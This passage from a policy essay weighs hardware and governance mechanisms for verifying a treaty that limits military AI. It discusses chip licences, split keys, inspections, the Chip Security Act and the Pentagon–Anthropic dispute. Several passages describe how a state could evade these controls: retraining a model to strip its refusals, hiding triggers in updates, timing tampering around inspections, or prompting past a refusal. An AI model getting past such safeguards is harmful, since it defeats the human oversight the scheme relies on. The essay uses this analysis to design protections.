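A licence that only limits the number of operations would not protect B, because A could use the permitted operations for an attack. The licence would also have to list the approved models, and the chip would have to check a model's hash before running it. A could still retrain a copy, but to run it, A would have to defeat the chips or find others.

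Ansari compares three designs for metering the work a chip does, two of which could support licences. One spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks the licence independently. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or half a per cent of the transistors in an H100. An attacker would have to deal with many blocks, but all of them are physically exposed.

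The second design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a protected enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. The enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who breaks into it defeats the whole system. It is also unclear how much the monitoring would slow the chip. The third design adapts performance counters that chips already have. It would be the cheapest but also the weakest, because engineers built the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them.

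A licence is useful to B only if A cannot issue it to itself. Suppose every licence needs signatures from two of three parties: A, B and a neutral State C. A could not license a new model alone, and B could not shut down A's military AI without C's help. Each party would sign separately, so nobody would have to assemble the whole key in one place, where someone could copy it. The mathematics for this is well established, but it would be harder to find a State C that both sides trust and that can resist pressure from A.

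Splitting the key prevents picking but not bypassing, because A would still have the chips in its own laboratories.

C could instead host the model in its own data centre and let A use it remotely. A would have no weights to retrain if it had also trained the model there and kept no copy, but B could not easily confirm this. A would also be sending military secrets through another country. After the cap on Ukraine's Starshield terminals, few armed forces are likely to want to depend on such a host during a war.

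| Mechanism | Effect on warning time | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | B notices a changed model sooner | Covers only chips in the scheme | Partly available, but not proven against a state |
| Location check | B notices moved chips sooner | Does not identify the model | Close, though the industry disputes this |
| Licence tied to approved models | A needs longer to use a retrained model | A can work on the chips | Years away |
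| Split key | A cannot license a new model alone | Needs chips that enforce licences | Mathematics ready, chips not |
| Hosting by a third state | A needs a replacement model or its own copy | A may have kept a copy | Possible now, but hard to accept |

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative, and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. These include metering on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the hardware. For on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for chips with the feature to become widespread. A project started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

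AI tools may shorten the design work, but countries would still have to replace their existing chips. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to bring every manufacturer into an agreement.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

Designers of these chips disagree about how strongly the chips should resist tampering. O'Gara and colleagues consider robust protection essential, potentially even against states, while Ansari would settle for making tampering detectable.

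Ansari's standard seems more realistic for States A and B. A has skilled engineers and years to work with, and it can ruin hundreds of chips while learning how to open one. No public test shows that any enclosure would survive this. At nuclear plants, the IAEA also aims to catch states that cheat rather than make misuse impossible, so it seals equipment, installs cameras and sends inspectors.

Tamper evidence works much better against cheating on a large scale. Suppose A has 100,000 declared chips and inspectors examine 1,000 at random. If A has altered 1,000 of them, the inspectors are almost certain to find at least one. If it has altered only 13, enough to run one copy of a retrained model, their chance is about 12 per cent:

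chance of finding one ≈ 1 − 0.99<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.12

The inspectors also have to arrive in time. If they come every three months, A can start the day after they leave. The seals would then warn B in time only if A needed more than three months to open the chips and put the retrained model to use, and nobody knows whether A would need that long.

Tamper evidence is of little help with smuggled chips, because no inspector will ever visit them. A chip that has to stop working in a smuggler's hands needs stronger internal protection than one that inspectors can check.

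### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of this technology for a different purpose: to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for such chips when they go abroad (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

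The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances looked good. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal describes his agreement as the last approval needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Scott had not signalled support for the chip bills before.

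The industry has given mixed accounts of whether the tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing. Foster's account became easier to believe on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt software that can track the chips for government audits.

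The law might still produce fairly weak checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let the department choose among several methods, including timed location signals and "periodic" visits by auditors. Rehman points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits.

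The Act would do little for B directly. It covers exported chips, so it would not apply to American military data centres at home, and it would let Washington check on other countries but not the reverse. Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). But if the Act makes location checks common, a later treaty could use equipment that manufacturers have already tested.

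### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

All these mechanisms require A to accept a limit that someone else partly controls. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gives some idea of how a government might react.

American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

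The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Even so, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He added that the Pentagon had other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

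Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. The formal designation followed in early March. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He was partly reacting to the fact that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

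Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system.

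On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rested on a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

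Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November, so the September ruling still stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the government since 2018.

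There is a reasonable argument for the government's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. An officer planning an operation needs to know that the software will work. If A's government objects to such control in a contract with a company in its own country, it is unlikely to welcome a licence that C must sign.

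Still, the dispute is imperfect evidence about treaties. The California court concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic and did not really fear sabotage. Within weeks of the designation, agencies were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company. Hegseth objected to a company having a veto, whereas the government would have negotiated a treaty limit itself and received something in return. The United States accepted the bomber conversions under New START as part of such an exchange.

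The appeals court's remark about amber points to a more lasting problem for B. A's armed forces would also want new models, perhaps several a year. B would have to test every version, and each one would give A another chance to weaken the refusal or hide a trigger. If B were slow to approve an update, A would have to keep using an outdated model or break the agreement.

Government users may also come to see refusals as faults. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to get them through. This was sensible, since the agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but it shows how routine it can be for a developer to loosen a restriction when a government customer complains.

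### Haste, unauthorised use and leaks

A trained refusal can still protect B from people in A who cannot retrain the model. An officer who wanted to attack B without orders could use the model but would not have the weights or the computers needed to fine-tune it. A's government is a separate keyholder for that officer, as the American government is for the troops who guard a locked bomb. The refusal is weaker than a PAL because the officer might find a prompt that gets past it. However, A can combine it with filters and monitoring on its own servers.

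The restriction could also slow down A's leaders in a crisis. Suppose they wrongly believe that B has launched an attack, and they order the model to strike back. If the model refuses and A needs three days to retrain and test it, B would have too little time to prepare for war, but A may have enough time to discover the mistake. This works only if A has no unrestricted model ready and the restriction has no self-defence exception that the false alarm would trigger.

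A has its own reasons to want these protections, since no government wants a junior officer or a false alarm to start a war. This part of the promise is more believable because A would lose something by breaking it. The American military accepted PALs partly because the locks were useful to it.

Removing the refusal would also involve people such as the engineers who retrain the model, the testers who check the result and the officials who approve the work. Any of them might object, delay the work or leak it. If 20 people know and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 33 per cent. With three people, it is about 6 per cent. A leak could alert B within days, but that would still be little warning if A needs only a few days to finish.

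There is some evidence that AI engineers would object. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to Clearinghouse's record. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed one. But signing a public brief is much safer than revealing a secret military project, which could lead to prison. State A could also choose people who agreed with the plan, or keep the group very small by giving much of the work to AI agents.

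A could make secret retraining harder by requiring several separate offices to approve any change to the model, and by letting B's inspectors interview the engineers in private. Neither measure needs new chips, so A could adopt both long before licensed hardware was ready. The measures would not help if A's leaders assigned the retraining to a few people whom the inspectors never met.
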